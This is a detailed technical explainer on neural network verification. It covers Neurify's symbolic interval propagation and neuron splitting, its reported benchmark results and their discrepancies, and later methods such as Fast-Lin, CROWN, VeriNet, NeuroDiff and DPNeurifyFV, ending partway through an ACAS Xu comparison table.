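Neurify propagates symbolic intervals through the network and then works as follows.

1. Ask a linear solver whether any input in the box could violate the property according to the relaxed output expressions. If none could, the property holds.
2. If the solver returns such an input, run the real network on it. If the output violates the property, report a counterexample and stop.
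3. If the real network passes, the alarm came from the relaxation. Choose an unstable neuron and split it into its on and off cases.
4. Add each case as a linear constraint on the inputs, and check both cases in the same way.

The property holds once the solver has ruled out a violation in every case.

For a classifier, the solver looks for an input x in the box with

Eq_low(t) − Eq_up(o) < 0,

where Eq_low(t) is the lower expression for the score of the correct class t and Eq_up(o) is the upper expression for another class o. If no such input exists, o can never score higher than t. Proving that an image keeps its label takes one such check for every other class.

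Neurify needs a solver because concretization is exact only on a box, and a constraint such as x ≤ y ties two inputs together, so the remaining region is not a box. The resulting linear program is fairly small in that its only variables are the network's inputs and each split adds a single constraint. Ehlers's method also had variables for the neurons.

### Two small examples

The conference poster by Wang and colleagues shows a network that computes f = ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y), for x and y in [0, 1]. The property to verify is that f never exceeds 5.5. The second ReLU is always on. The first is unstable because 2x − 3y ranges over [−3, 2], so Neurify bounds it from above by 0.4(2x − 3y + 3).

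| Case | Constraint | Upper expression for f | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | none | 1.8x + 2.8y + 1.2 | 5.8, at x = 1, y = 1 |
| First ReLU on | 2x − 3y > 0 | 3x + y | about 3.67, near x = 1, y = 2/3 |
| First ReLU off | 2x − 3y ≤ 0 | x + 4y | 5, at x = 1, y = 1 |

Before the split, the solver returns x = 1, y = 1 as a possible violation, but the real network outputs 5 at that point, so this is a false alarm. In the on case, the solver finds that the maximum of 3x + y − 5.5 is about −1.83, so no violation is possible. The off case also stays below the limit, which completes the proof.

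The constraints are not essential here, since 3x + y is at most 4 over the whole box, but they are in the earlier example, f = ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y + 1), with x in [1, 3] and y in [0, 2]. Neurify's relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.25, while the true maximum is 1. Splitting on the sign of x − y gives two cases. When x > y, f equals y − 1, which is at most 1. When x ≤ y, f equals x − 1. Without the constraint x ≤ y, the upper bound for this case would be 2, reached at x = 3, which is worse than the bound before the split. With the constraint, x cannot exceed 2, because y is at most 2, so f cannot exceed 1.

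### Recomputing the bounds after a split

Reviewer 1 of the paper by Wang and colleagues asked how Neurify updates the concrete bounds l and u of the other neurons after a split. One possibility was to repeat the propagation and intersect the split neuron's interval with the positive or negative numbers. The reviewer suspected the linear solver could provide tighter bounds, which would improve the relaxations.

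The final paper does not state directly whether Neurify recomputes the output expressions after a split, but its formulas number them separately for the two cases, which implies that it does. Henriksen and Lomuscio, who studied the released program, report that Neurify passes the new constraint to both the propagation and the solver, and repeats the propagation from the split neuron's layer onward. Earlier layers keep their expressions.

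They describe concretization as using only the limits on the inputs, so a split affects later bounds by removing a relaxation and does not shrink the box. Suppose the second example had a later neuron with the weighted sum x − 2.5. This sum ranges over [−1.5, 0.5] on the box, so the neuron is unstable. In the off case, x is at most 2, so the sum is at most −0.5 and the neuron is always off. Concretization over the box misses this. The reimplementation by Liu and colleagues would detect it, because it finds the bounds by linear programming over the constrained region, as the reviewer had suggested. These tighter bounds require many more solver calls.

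### Which neuron to split

Neurify prioritizes neurons with a large output gradient, those whose input can strongly affect the output. It bounds these gradients with a backward pass, as ReluVal does for the inputs. The Neurify paper describes this as a ranking of all unstable neurons. According to Henriksen and Lomuscio, however, the released program splits every unstable neuron in one layer of a fully connected network before moving to the next.

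When the program splits neurons from front to back, each split can tighten the relaxations in all later layers. The constraints also stay exact, because by the time the program reaches a neuron, every earlier ReLU is either stable or already split, so the neuron's lower and upper expressions coincide. But the program may split many unimportant neurons first, and each early split forces it to recompute most of the network.

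If earlier neurons are still relaxed, Eq_low and Eq_up differ. The on case must include every input for which the weighted sum might be positive, so its constraint is Eq_up > 0. Likewise, the constraint for the off case is Eq_low ≤ 0. Some inputs then belong to both cases, which slows the search but keeps it sound.

Henriksen and Lomuscio found that the released program got this wrong on a convolutional network. It never split neurons in the convolutional layers at the front, so relaxation errors remained, but it left those errors out of the constraints. An input that gave a neuron a positive weighted sum could then appear only in the off case, where the program treats the neuron's output as zero, so a violation at that input could go unnoticed. Henriksen and Lomuscio corrected the constraints for their own tests. It is unclear whether the version used for the 2018 results had the same error.

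VeriNet, which Henriksen and Lomuscio built on Neurify's approach, instead splits the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the output, regardless of its layer. This was usually faster, but Neurify's order did better on four hard cases, and VeriNet timed out on three of them. A direct estimate of a neuron's effect ignores the relaxations that a split would tighten in later layers. In *DEEPSPLIT*, Henriksen and Lomuscio added this indirect effect to the ranking and reported speedups of one to two orders of magnitude.

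### Exact answers and the number of cases

Splitting all n unstable neurons makes the analysis exact. In each of the resulting 2ⁿ cases, every ReLU is either the identity or zero, so the network is linear and the solver's answer is correct. Wang and colleagues use this argument to prove that the union of the output ranges over all the cases is the true output range. With exact arithmetic and unlimited time, Neurify's search must therefore end with a proof or a counterexample.

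ReluVal has no such guarantee, and could never finish the earlier proof that ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is at most 0. Splitting both neurons completes the proof. Of the four resulting cases, two are impossible because x cannot be both positive and non-positive, and the output is exactly 0 in the other two.

The maximum number of cases grows with the number of unstable neurons, not the number of inputs, so splitting neurons suits images better than bisecting inputs does. A network with 48 ReLUs has at most 2⁴⁸ cases (about 3 × 10¹⁴), regardless of how many pixels the image has. Splitting a neuron also helps more than halving one pixel's range, because it removes that neuron's relaxation error completely.

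Splitting a first-layer neuron cuts the input box along a slanted plane, while bisection can cut only parallel to the box's sides. In *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, Hjort and Rezine (2026) take up this idea and split the input space along arbitrary hyperplanes.

In practice the search needs far fewer than 2ⁿ cases, because it stops splitting a case as soon as the solver rules out a violation there, and some combinations of on and off neurons are impossible. But Wang and colleagues found that the running time still rose exponentially with the depth of the search tree on 37 ACAS Xu properties and 60 handwritten-digit properties that Neurify proved.

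### Aircraft networks

Wang and colleagues wrote Neurify in about 26,000 lines of C and tested it on a server with 8 cores. Since the cases are independent, each thread can check a different case with its own copy of the linear solver lp_solve. They ran Neurify on the same fifteen ACAS Xu properties as ReluVal, and it decided every case, proving 141 and finding violations in 37.

| Property | ReluVal (s) | Neurify (s) | Speedup |
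|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,603 | 459 | 31.83× |
| 2 | 117,243 | 16,492 | 7.11× |
| 3 | 19,019 | 601 | 31.66× |
| 4 | 442 | 55 | 8.10× |
| 5 | 217 | 21 | 10.15× |
| 6 | 47 | 1.5 | 31.48× |
| 7 | 9,240 | 564 | 16.40× |
| 8 | 40 | 33 | 1.22× |
| 9 | 15,640 | 921 | 16.98× |
| 10 | 11 | 1.2 | 9.43× |
| 11 | 28 | 0.6 | 44.98× |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.80× |
| 13 | 148 | 38 | 3.89× |
| 14 | 289 | 23 | 12.64× |
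| 15 | 877 | 92 | 9.56× |

Wang and colleagues report that Neurify was 20 times faster than ReluVal on average, but the speedups in their table have a mean of 15.7 and a median of 10.2. ReluVal's total time is 9.2 times Neurify's. Neurify was slower only on property 12, by less than 0.03 seconds. The paper also reports a 5,000-fold speedup over Reluplex, described as an average in one place and a maximum in another. Neither description matches the table, where the mean is about 14,000, the median about 1,100 and the maximum nearly 149,000.

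These times are not evidence that splitting neurons helps. Henriksen and Lomuscio report that the code for the ACAS Xu experiments still bisected the inputs, much as ReluVal does, so the speedup must come mainly from the tighter relaxation and differences in programming. They consider input bisection a reasonable choice for these networks because they have only five inputs and layers of 50 neurons.

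The ReluVal times also come from its original paper. In the later comparison in *NNV*, ReluVal ran much faster on properties 3 and 4, beating even the Neurify times above. Later versions of ReluVal adopted Neurify's style of relaxation, which may explain part of the improvement.

### Handwritten digits

The MNIST experiments are a better test of neuron splitting because the images have 784 pixels. Wang and colleagues used three fully connected networks with two hidden layers each and allowed every pixel to change by up to ε. Henriksen and Lomuscio repeated the test in 2019 with the same networks and the same limit of one hour per image. Each entry gives the number of images proved robust, followed by the number with a counterexample.

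| Network and test | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 ReLUs, 2018 | 85 / 15 | 73 / 27 | 71 / 29 | 34 / 66 | 4 / 96 |
| 48 ReLUs, 2019 | 95 / 5 | 90 / 9 | 73 / 27 | 24 / 76 | 8 / 92 |
| 100 ReLUs, 2018 | 100 / 0 | 89 / 11 | 68 / 26 | 9 / 74 | 5 / 83 |
| 100 ReLUs, 2019 | 97 / 3 | 93 / 7 | 78 / 22 | 27 / 69 | 4 / 86 |
| 1,024 ReLUs, 2018 | 96 / 0 | 87 / 4 | 79 / 8 | 33 / 6 | 27 / 23 |
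| 1,024 ReLUs, 2019 | 98 / 2 | 95 / 5 | 27 / 5 | 0 / 14 | 0 / 22 |

The entries are out of 100 images, with two exceptions in the 2019 test. The total was 99 for the 100-ReLU network at the two largest values of ε, and 47 to 49 for the 1,024-ReLU network at the three largest.

In both tests, Neurify decided nearly every case on the two small networks. In a separate comparison with a 20-minute limit, it decided more cases than either ReluVal or Reluplex.

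The two tests gave conflicting results for the largest network. Wang and colleagues report 33 proofs at ε = 10 and 27 at ε = 15, but Henriksen and Lomuscio obtained none with either Neurify or VeriNet. A different choice of images could hardly explain a gap this large. The cause is uncertain because the 2019 test used a later version of Neurify and ran it with fewer threads to avoid running out of memory. The 2018 proofs at these two settings need confirmation.

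The number of decided cases can fall and then rise as ε grows. On the largest network in 2018, it dropped from 87 at ε = 5 to 39 at ε = 10 and then rose to 50 at ε = 15. Wang and colleagues explain that intermediate boxes are the hardest because small boxes are easy to prove safe and large ones contain many counterexamples.

### Malware detectors and a driving network

Drebin is a collection of Android apps, and the networks trained on it use 545,334 yes-or-no features to recognize malware. Wang and colleagues checked whether adding permissions to a malicious app, without changing what it does, could make a network classify it as benign. They tested 100 apps with limits from 10 to 200, presumably on how many features could change.

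The paper's detailed table seems to have its "safe" and "violated" rows swapped. As printed, violations become rarer as the permitted change grows, and the totals in the summary table are the other way round. With the rows exchanged, Neurify proved all 100 apps safe on each of the three networks when the permitted change was limited to 10. At a limit of 200, it proved 77 safe and found 12 violations on the network with 100 ReLUs. On the network with 400 ReLUs, it proved only 11 safe, found 15 violations and left 74 undecided. The number of ReLUs therefore mattered a great deal, even with the same number of inputs. If only the features under test varied, the effective number of inputs was far below 545,334.

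The largest network, DAVE, steers a car from camera images. It has 30,000 inputs and 10,276 ReLUs, and Wang and colleagues describe Neurify as the first formal tool to check a driving network of this size. They used ten images and checked whether the steering angle stayed within 30 degrees of its original value.

| Permitted change | Limit | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel separately | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
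| Each pixel separately | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Each pixel separately | 5 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Each pixel separately | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 70 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Brightness | 100 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Contrast | factor 0.99 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | factor 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

When pixels could change separately, Neurify proved half the images safe at a limit of 1 and none at 5. The program can therefore run on a network with over 10,000 ReLUs, but its proofs cover only tiny changes. Reviewer 1 objected more broadly that such boxes make up "a tiny sliver" of the edits an attacker could make.

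Brightness is much easier because all pixels shift by the same amount, so only one quantity varies. Neurify halves all the input ranges together, so its boxes lie along the diagonal of the full box. These boxes are enough because every permitted image lies on that diagonal.

### The contribution of each technique

To test the relaxation by itself, Wang and colleagues compared its output ranges with those of naive interval propagation on 100 digit images.

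| Network | Average width, naive intervals | Average width, Neurify | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 ReLUs | 111.87 | 52.22 | 53% |
| 100 ReLUs | 230.27 | 101.72 | 56% |
| 1,024 ReLUs | 1,271.19 | 624.27 | 51% |

The Neurify paper describes this as an improvement of over 100% because the naive ranges are more than twice as wide, so the relaxation roughly halves the width. The comparison doesn't show how much Neurify improves on ReluVal, whose bounds are also tighter than naive intervals. The paper reports that Neurify cuts overestimation error by 59.64% compared with ReluVal, and Liu and colleagues repeat this figure in their survey. However, the paper has no table supporting the figure and doesn't name the networks or boxes used to calculate it.

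A second test measured the effect of splitting neurons on a convolutional digit network with 4,804 ReLUs, using 100 images for each ε. The table combines these results with the paper's separate count of proofs and violations, which has matching totals.

| ε | Undecided without splitting | Undecided with splitting | Proved with splitting | Violated with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
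| 2 | 2 | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 | 93 | 2 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 | 86 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 9 |
| 15 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

Splitting helped most with proofs at ε = 5, where undecided cases fell from 58 to 12. Since only two images had counterexamples, at least 44 of the 46 newly decided cases were proofs. At ε = 25, all 55 decided cases were violations. Wang and colleagues summarize the table by saying that splitting decided 18.88% more cases on average, which corresponds to 151 additional cases out of 800. At least 84 of the 151 were violations, so the average is a poor measure of how much splitting helps to prove safety.

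Wang and colleagues call the undecided cases timeouts. Reviewer 3 asked how a run could time out with refinement switched off, since it would have nothing to repeat. The final paper does not explain this. These cases may be inconclusive after a single pass.

In the 2019 tests, Henriksen and Lomuscio found that Neurify left 11 of 50 images undecided on this network at ε = 5 and 45 at ε = 10. None of these were timeouts. Neurify had split every neuron it could and stopped without an answer. Because it never split neurons in the convolutional layers, the proof that splitting gives exact results did not apply.

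A third test measured the contribution of each technique on the fully connected digit networks, with a time limit of 10 minutes. Wang and colleagues first added the new relaxation to ReluVal but kept its input bisection. This version decided 15% more cases on average than the original, but still usually timed out at large ε. Replacing bisection with neuron splitting raised the gain over ReluVal to as much as 65%. For inputs with many dimensions, changing the search strategy therefore helped more than changing the bounds.

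### Finding counterexamples

Wang and colleagues also compared Neurify with the Carlini–Wagner attack on 60 digit cases in which Neurify had already found a violation, so Neurify's score was bound to be 100%. The attack found 43% of the violations with 5 random starting points and 47% with 20.

Later experiments suggest that Neurify made too little use of the solver's proposed inputs. It runs the network on each one and discards it if it doesn't violate the property. VeriNet first follows the gradient for a few steps from that input, since a real counterexample may be nearby. On 1,344 cases with the fully connected digit networks, VeriNet found 454 violations in a total of 9.66 seconds, all but one without splitting a neuron. Neurify found 444 in 6,023 seconds and timed out after an hour on nine of the ten it missed.

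## Dependence between hidden neurons and how later methods recover it (2018–2022)

Splitting makes up for loose bounds, so tighter bounds mean fewer splits. ReluVal and Neurify write all their bounds in terms of the network's inputs, which lets terms in the same input cancel, but they have no terms for hidden neurons. If two neurons in the next layer both use the same unstable neuron, the bounds may use its highest value in one place and its lowest in the other, although it has only one value at a time. Several methods from 2018 to 2022 prevent this by tracking hidden neurons as well.

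### One neuron with two values

An example network has one input, a, between −2 and 2, and one neuron in its first hidden layer, r = ReLU(a). Two neurons in the next layer both compute ReLU(r + 1), and the output is the first minus the second, so it is always 0.

ReluVal bounds r by the constants 0 and 2. Each next-layer neuron then lies between 1 and 3, and the output interval is [−2, 2]. Neurify bounds r between the parallel lines a/2 and a/2 + 1, so each next-layer neuron lies between a/2 + 1 and a/2 + 2. Neither can be negative, so both ReLUs are stable. The upper bound on the output is

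(a/2 + 2) − (a/2 + 1) = 1,

and the lower bound is −1 for the same reason. The terms in a cancel, but one copy of r takes its upper line and the other its lower line, so the gap of 1 between the lines remains.

All the error starts at unstable ReLUs, but later layers can enlarge it even when their own ReLUs are stable. Here the final subtraction doubles the interval's width in both methods. Symbolic intervals recover dependencies between hidden neurons only where they appear in the expressions in terms of the inputs.

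The loss is easy to calculate when all later ReLUs are always on. Suppose the two lines of an unstable neuron are a distance g apart. Let W₁ be the weights from this neuron to the next layer, and W₂ the weights from there to the output. The neuron's total weight on the output is W₂W₁, the sum over all paths of the products of their weights, so its relaxation should widen the output interval by |W₂W₁|g. ReluVal and Neurify widen it by |W₂||W₁|g, because they take absolute values before adding the paths. In the example, the two paths have weights 1 and −1, so |W₂W₁| is 0 and |W₂||W₁| is 2.

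With 50 paths of equal weight and random signs, the total would have an average magnitude of about 5.6 times the weight of one path. Adding absolute values gives 50 times that weight, about nine times as much, and the factor applies again at each further layer. Trained weights are not random, so this is only a rough guide, but it explains why the loss matters most in deep networks.

### Making the copies cancel

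Back-substitution works backwards from the output. Both next-layer neurons have stable ReLUs, so it replaces each with r + 1 and gets (r + 1) − (r + 1) = 0. The r terms cancel before the method has to use either of r's lines. If r had remained, the upper bound would have used its upper line for a positive coefficient and its lower line for a negative one.

A forward method can get the same result by introducing a new variable v for the value of r. It stores the two lines as bounds on v and passes v to the next layer as both the lower and the upper expression. Both next-layer neurons then equal v + 1, so their difference is 0.

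One can also write r = a/2 + e, where e is an unknown error between 0 and 1. Both next-layer neurons equal a/2 + e + 1, so the shared error cancels along with a. Apart from its scale, e is a noise symbol from affine arithmetic.

None of this helps in the earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 2], where two neurons have the same input. Each neuron gets its own variable or error term, and nothing in the calculation sets the two equal. With Neurify's lines, the gap at each neuron is 2/3, so all of these methods return [−2/3, 2/3], as Neurify does.

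### Neurify among the methods of 2018

Neurify was one of several methods in 2018 to use this pair of parallel lines. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presented Fast-Lin, which combines the lines with back-substitution. Fast-Lin starts from the last layer's weights and multiplies them by the slopes of the ReLUs before that layer, then by the previous layer's weights, and repeats these steps back to the inputs. The slope is 1 for a ReLU that is always on, 0 for one that is always off and u/(u − l) for an unstable one.

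Because the lines are parallel, the upper and lower bounds have the same coefficients and differ only in their constants. The upper bound includes the gaps of the unstable neurons whose total weight on the output is positive, and the lower bound includes the gaps of those whose total weight is negative.

Wong and Kolter derived the same calculation from Ehlers's triangle. They treated the relaxed network as a linear program and studied its dual, a related problem in which every permitted choice of the variables gives a valid bound. Weng and colleagues report that their procedure matches Wong and Kolter's for one choice of these variables. Weng and colleagues chose their lines for speed, whereas Wang and colleagues chose theirs to minimize the maximum error.

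Zonotopes also lead to these lines. A zonotope is the set of values that several affine expressions can take when they share noise symbols. Kern and colleagues point out that zonotope methods can only use parallel lines. If parallel lines around the ReLU have slope λ, the gap between them is at least the larger of −λl and (1 − λ)u. The gap can be smallest when these two values are equal, which happens at Neurify's slope, u/(u − l). For r, this gives r = a/2 + 1/2 + ε/2, with ε in [−1, 1].

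Fast-Lin and a zonotope method produce the same output bounds in exact arithmetic if they use these lines and the same ranges for every neuron. Both add up the same products of weights, slopes and gaps, but Fast-Lin works backward from the output while the zonotope method works forward from the input.

Unlike them, Neurify, as its paper describes it, carries pairs of expressions forward without tracking hidden neurons and uses separate relaxation, which gives the lower and upper expressions their own ranges. Neither difference matters in a network with one hidden layer, but in deeper networks either approach can be tighter.

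| Output | True range | Neurify's paper | Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(r + 1) − ReLU(r + 1) | 0 | [−1, 1] | 0 |
| ReLU(x − ReLU(x − y)) − x, for x in [1, 3] and y in [0, 2] | [−3, 0] | [−3, 0.75] | [−3, 0.84] |

The second row simplifies the earlier two-layer example. It uses the unstable neuron ReLU(x − y) only once, so tracking that neuron does not help. Neurify's upper expression for x − ReLU(x − y) is 0.25x + 0.75y, which is never negative, so separate relaxation leaves it unchanged. Fast-Lin has a single range for this weighted sum, [−0.5, 2.25], and must relax it because that range spans zero.

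*Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (2021) places Fast-Lin and Neurify in one framework, which it credits to Fast-Lin. Fast-Lin's bounds are not always tighter than naive intervals, although the paper describes them as tighter. In the earlier network where Neurify's bounds on the neuron p were wider than naive intervals, Fast-Lin's bounds equal Neurify's because only one hidden layer comes before p.

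The Neurify paper describes Fast-Lin as concurrent work that uses a similar relaxation. Wang and colleagues add that such a relaxation struggles without refinement, citing their test on the convolutional digit network with neuron splitting switched off. That test used Neurify's own relaxation, so it doesn't measure how well Fast-Lin would have done.

### How many passes back-substitution needs

A neuron's lines depend on its range, so back-substitution must bound every neuron before it can bound the output. Weng and colleagues start with the first layer, use its ranges to bound the second, and continue through the network, running a new backward pass for each layer. For an ACAS Xu network, which has seven layers of weights, back-substitution takes 0 + 1 + … + 6 = 21 steps from one layer to the previous one, while Neurify takes six forward steps.

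Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, generalized Fast-Lin to CROWN, in which the two lines that bound a neuron's output can have different slopes, so the upper and lower bounds need separate coefficients. CROWN's computation grows as m²n³ for a network with m layers of n neurons each. DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues, 2019) also uses back-substitution with lines of different slopes.

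Both methods keep each hidden neuron in the expression until the backward pass reaches its layer. But they cannot use separate relaxation, because they describe each weighted sum with one exact expression in terms of the previous layer's neurons and so have no separate lower and upper expressions to relax.

### Error terms in VeriNet

VeriNet carries shared error terms forward, a method Henriksen and Lomuscio call error-based symbolic interval propagation. Each neuron has one linear expression, which gives its value if every earlier unstable neuron lies on its lower line. A matrix of errors records how much that value could change if an earlier neuron lay on its upper line instead.

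1. To compute the next layer's weighted sums, multiply the expressions and the errors by the weights, keeping their signs.
2. To find a neuron's range, add all its negative errors to the minimum of its expression and all its positive errors to the maximum.
3. At an unstable ReLU, multiply the expression and its errors by u/(u − l), then add a new error of −ul/(u − l) for this neuron.

In the example, r has the expression a/2 and an error of 1. This error carries over to both neurons in the next layer, and the final subtraction gives 1 − 1 = 0.

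The calculation is more informative if the next-layer neurons are unstable too. Suppose both compute ReLU(r − 0.5). The computed bounds on their weighted sums are [−1.5, 1.5], so the slope is 0.5 and each ReLU adds an error of 0.75.

| Quantity | Expression | Error from r | Error from first neuron | Error from second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | a/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r − 0.5 | a/2 − 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
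| First ReLU(r − 0.5) | a/4 − 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Second ReLU(r − 0.5) | a/4 − 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Output (first minus second) | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

The error from r cancels, but the errors from the two next-layer neurons do not, because the method treats those neurons as independent. The output interval is [−0.75, 0.75], compared with Neurify's [−1.375, 1.375] and a true value of 0.

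The same cancellation helps when VeriNet compares the scores of two classes. It subtracts one score's errors from the other's before adding up the positive differences, so an error that raises both scores equally has no effect. VeriNet also uses the errors to estimate which neuron it should split.

For curved activation functions such as the sigmoid, where the lines may not be parallel, VeriNet uses the largest gap between them. This is sound but loses some precision.

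Although there is only one forward pass, the error matrix gains columns as the pass moves through the network. If every ReLU in an ACAS Xu network were unstable, each output neuron would have 300 errors in addition to the six coefficients of its expression. The total work can then grow with the square of the number of layers, as it does for back-substitution.

VeriNet could analyze a network with 56,384 ReLUs that classifies small color images from the CIFAR-10 collection. With pixel changes of at most 0.1, it proved the network robust on 43 of 50 images and found counterexamples for five, but with changes of up to 0.5 it proved robustness for none.

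Neurify's later program also uses error terms, so on the r + 1 example it would return 0, whereas the method in the paper returns [−1, 1]. Henriksen and Lomuscio's comparisons of the two programs therefore do not measure the benefit of error terms.

### Fresh variables in NeuroDiff

Fresh variables came from *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020), which addressed the slightly different problem of proving that two networks with the same layout, such as a network and its compressed copy, always give nearly the same output. Bounding each network separately and subtracting the results works badly because it loses the connection between the networks.

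In one example, *ReluDiff* (2020), which describes NeuroDiff's predecessor, compares a network that computes ReLU(2.1x) with one that computes ReLU(2x), for x in [−1, 1]. The true difference is between 0 and 0.1. Constant bounds at the unstable ReLUs give a difference of [−2, 2.1], and Neurify's linear bounds only narrow it to [−1.05, 1.1]. Giving each neuron its own variable wouldn't help, since the two neurons are separate.

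ReluDiff and NeuroDiff therefore bound the difference between each pair of matching neurons directly. In the example, the difference before the ReLUs is 0.1x. ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so the difference afterwards lies between 0 and 0.1x. ReluDiff usually uses constant bounds here. NeuroDiff uses the sloped lines 0.05x − 0.05 and 0.05x + 0.05, which keep the difference within [−0.1, 0.1].

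NeuroDiff then introduces a new variable for the difference at some unstable pairs. Paulsen and Wang illustrate the effect using a small network with two hidden layers and a copy of that network with its weights rounded to whole numbers.

| Method | Bounds on the difference between the outputs |
|---|---|
| Neurify's bounds for each network, subtracted | [−21.83, 21.12] |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] |
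| NeuroDiff without fresh variables | [−1.97, 1.42] |
| NeuroDiff with one fresh variable | [−1.65, 1.18] |

Most of the improvement comes from tracking differences. The fresh variable narrows the last interval by a further 17%.

A second test measured each technique on a digit network with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. The table gives the average bound on the output difference after one forward pass, so smaller numbers are better. The baseline is ReluDiff with Neurify's bounds for the individual neurons.

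| Permitted change per pixel | Baseline | Fresh variables only | Sloped lines only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 1.47 | 1.06 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 3.80 | 3.77 | 2.39 | 1.30 |

At a change of 8, fresh variables alone barely tighten the bound, but they nearly halve it when NeuroDiff also uses sloped lines. Paulsen and Wang say the variables work best when much of the network is stable. The likely reason is that replacing an expression with constants deletes any fresh variables in it before they can cancel, while sloped lines preserve them.

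On the ACAS Xu networks, with the stricter of two limits on the difference, NeuroDiff completed 138 of 143 proofs and the baseline completed 91. The paper's text gives the gain as 53 proofs, but the counts in its table differ by 47. These results are for pairs of networks, so they don't show how much fresh variables would improve Neurify on a single network.

### Why too many fresh variables make bounds worse

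When NeuroDiff introduces a variable, it stores the variable's bounds as expressions in the network's inputs only. If those bounds contain an earlier variable, NeuroDiff first replaces that variable with its stored bounds. Paulsen and Wang chose this rule because following chains of variables back through the network takes a lot of computation, especially when the search repeats the analysis for many boxes. The drawback is that introducing a new variable removes all earlier ones from the neuron's expression.

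The example with two copies of ReLU(r − 0.5) shows the effect, using Neurify's lines.

| Neurons with a fresh variable | Output range |
|---|---|
| None | [−1.375, 1.375] |
| r | [−0.75, 0.75] |
| r and both copies of ReLU(r − 0.5) | [−1.25, 1.25] |

If only r has a variable, v, each copy lies between 0.5v − 0.25 and 0.5v + 0.5, and v cancels in the subtraction. If the copies also get their own variables, NeuroDiff replaces v in their bounds, which become a/4 − 0.25 and a/4 + 1. Most of the benefit is then lost, because the output is the difference of two new variables with no record that both depend on r.

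The inputs disappear from the expressions in the same way. If every unstable neuron in a layer gets a fresh variable and all the other neurons are off, the next layer's expressions contain only the new variables, so inputs and earlier variables can no longer cancel between neurons in later layers.

Even a single fresh variable can loosen the output bound, because it interferes with separate relaxation. In the example ReLU(x − ReLU(x − y)) − x, replacing ReLU(x − y) with a variable v makes the lower and upper expressions for the inner weighted sum both x − v. The stored bounds allow x − v to be as low as −0.5, so the method must relax the upper expression, which Neurify could keep. This raises the upper bound on the output from 0.75 to 0.84, the same as Fast-Lin's.

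Each fresh variable also adds a coefficient to the expressions. With 5 inputs and 20 fresh variables, an expression has 26 numbers instead of 6, so a layer takes more than four times as many multiplications.

NeuroDiff limits this overhead by giving variables only to the earliest unstable neurons, whose errors can grow through the most layers. It uses N₁ + N₂/2 + N₃/3 + … variables in total, where Nₖ is the number of unstable neurons in layer k.

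### Selective fresh variables in DPNeurifyFV

Kern and colleagues applied fresh variables to single networks in DPNeurifyFV, a version of Neurify that also uses DeepPoly's lines. They found a weakness in NeuroDiff's rule when they bounded one output of an ACAS Xu network in a single pass. The first fresh variables tightened the bound, but adding too many made it much looser because whole layers lost their references to earlier variables.

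DPNeurifyFV therefore gives variables to at most a fixed share of the neurons in each layer, not counting those that are always off. Within a layer, it prefers unstable neurons with a wide concrete range, since confusing their lower and upper bounds would cause the largest errors. It introduces no variables in the last hidden layer because, Kern and colleagues argue, they would have no chance to cancel before the output layer. However, if the property compares two outputs, such a variable could still cancel in that comparison.

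For the lower line, the tool uses the adaptive slope described earlier, either 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area. Brix and Noll's test of this choice did not isolate its effect.

Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test, comparing the adaptive slope with Fast-Lin's while using back-substitution for both. On two large image networks, the adaptive slope increased the average input change they could prove harmless by 19% to 26%. It took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

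The adaptive slope can nevertheless undo the benefit of a fresh variable. In the first example, the input of r = ReLU(a) has the symmetric range [−2, 2]. Lower slopes 0 and 1 give relaxations of equal area, and the rule then picks 1, so the lower line is a itself, which falls to −2. The computed range of r + 1 is therefore [−1, 3], and both next-layer ReLUs count as unstable. With either a fresh variable or back-substitution, the output interval is then [−1, 1] instead of 0. Using the bound r ≥ 0 would restore the exact answer.

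Slopes and fresh variables can both change when the search halves a box, so the bounds on a smaller box are sometimes looser than those on the larger box. DPNeurifyFV prevents this by keeping the larger box's bounds wherever they are tighter, for hidden neurons as well as outputs.

It splits inputs, as ReluVal does, but not by smear value, which says little about how much relaxation error an input causes. DPNeurifyFV instead gives each input i the score

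½ · w(Xᵢ) · Σ(|lᵢⱼ| + |uᵢⱼ|),

where w(Xᵢ) is the width of the input's range, and lᵢⱼ and uᵢⱼ are its coefficients in the lower and upper expressions of neuron j. The sum covers all unstable neurons, so the rule favors the input whose halving would tighten their bounds most.

### The ACAS Xu test

Kern and colleagues tested DPNeurifyFV on properties 1 to 4 of all 45 ACAS Xu networks, which gave 180 tasks. They allowed up to 20 fresh variables, in at most half of each layer's eligible neurons, and limited each task to 60 seconds. They also ran two tools for comparison: ZoPE, which uses zonotopes, and nnenum, the highest-scoring tool on these networks in a 2021 competition. Each tool ran on a single thread.

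| Tool | Violations found | Properties proved | Undecided | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 44 | 131 | 5 | 1,048.20 |
| ZoPE | 44 | 132 | 4 | 205.90 |
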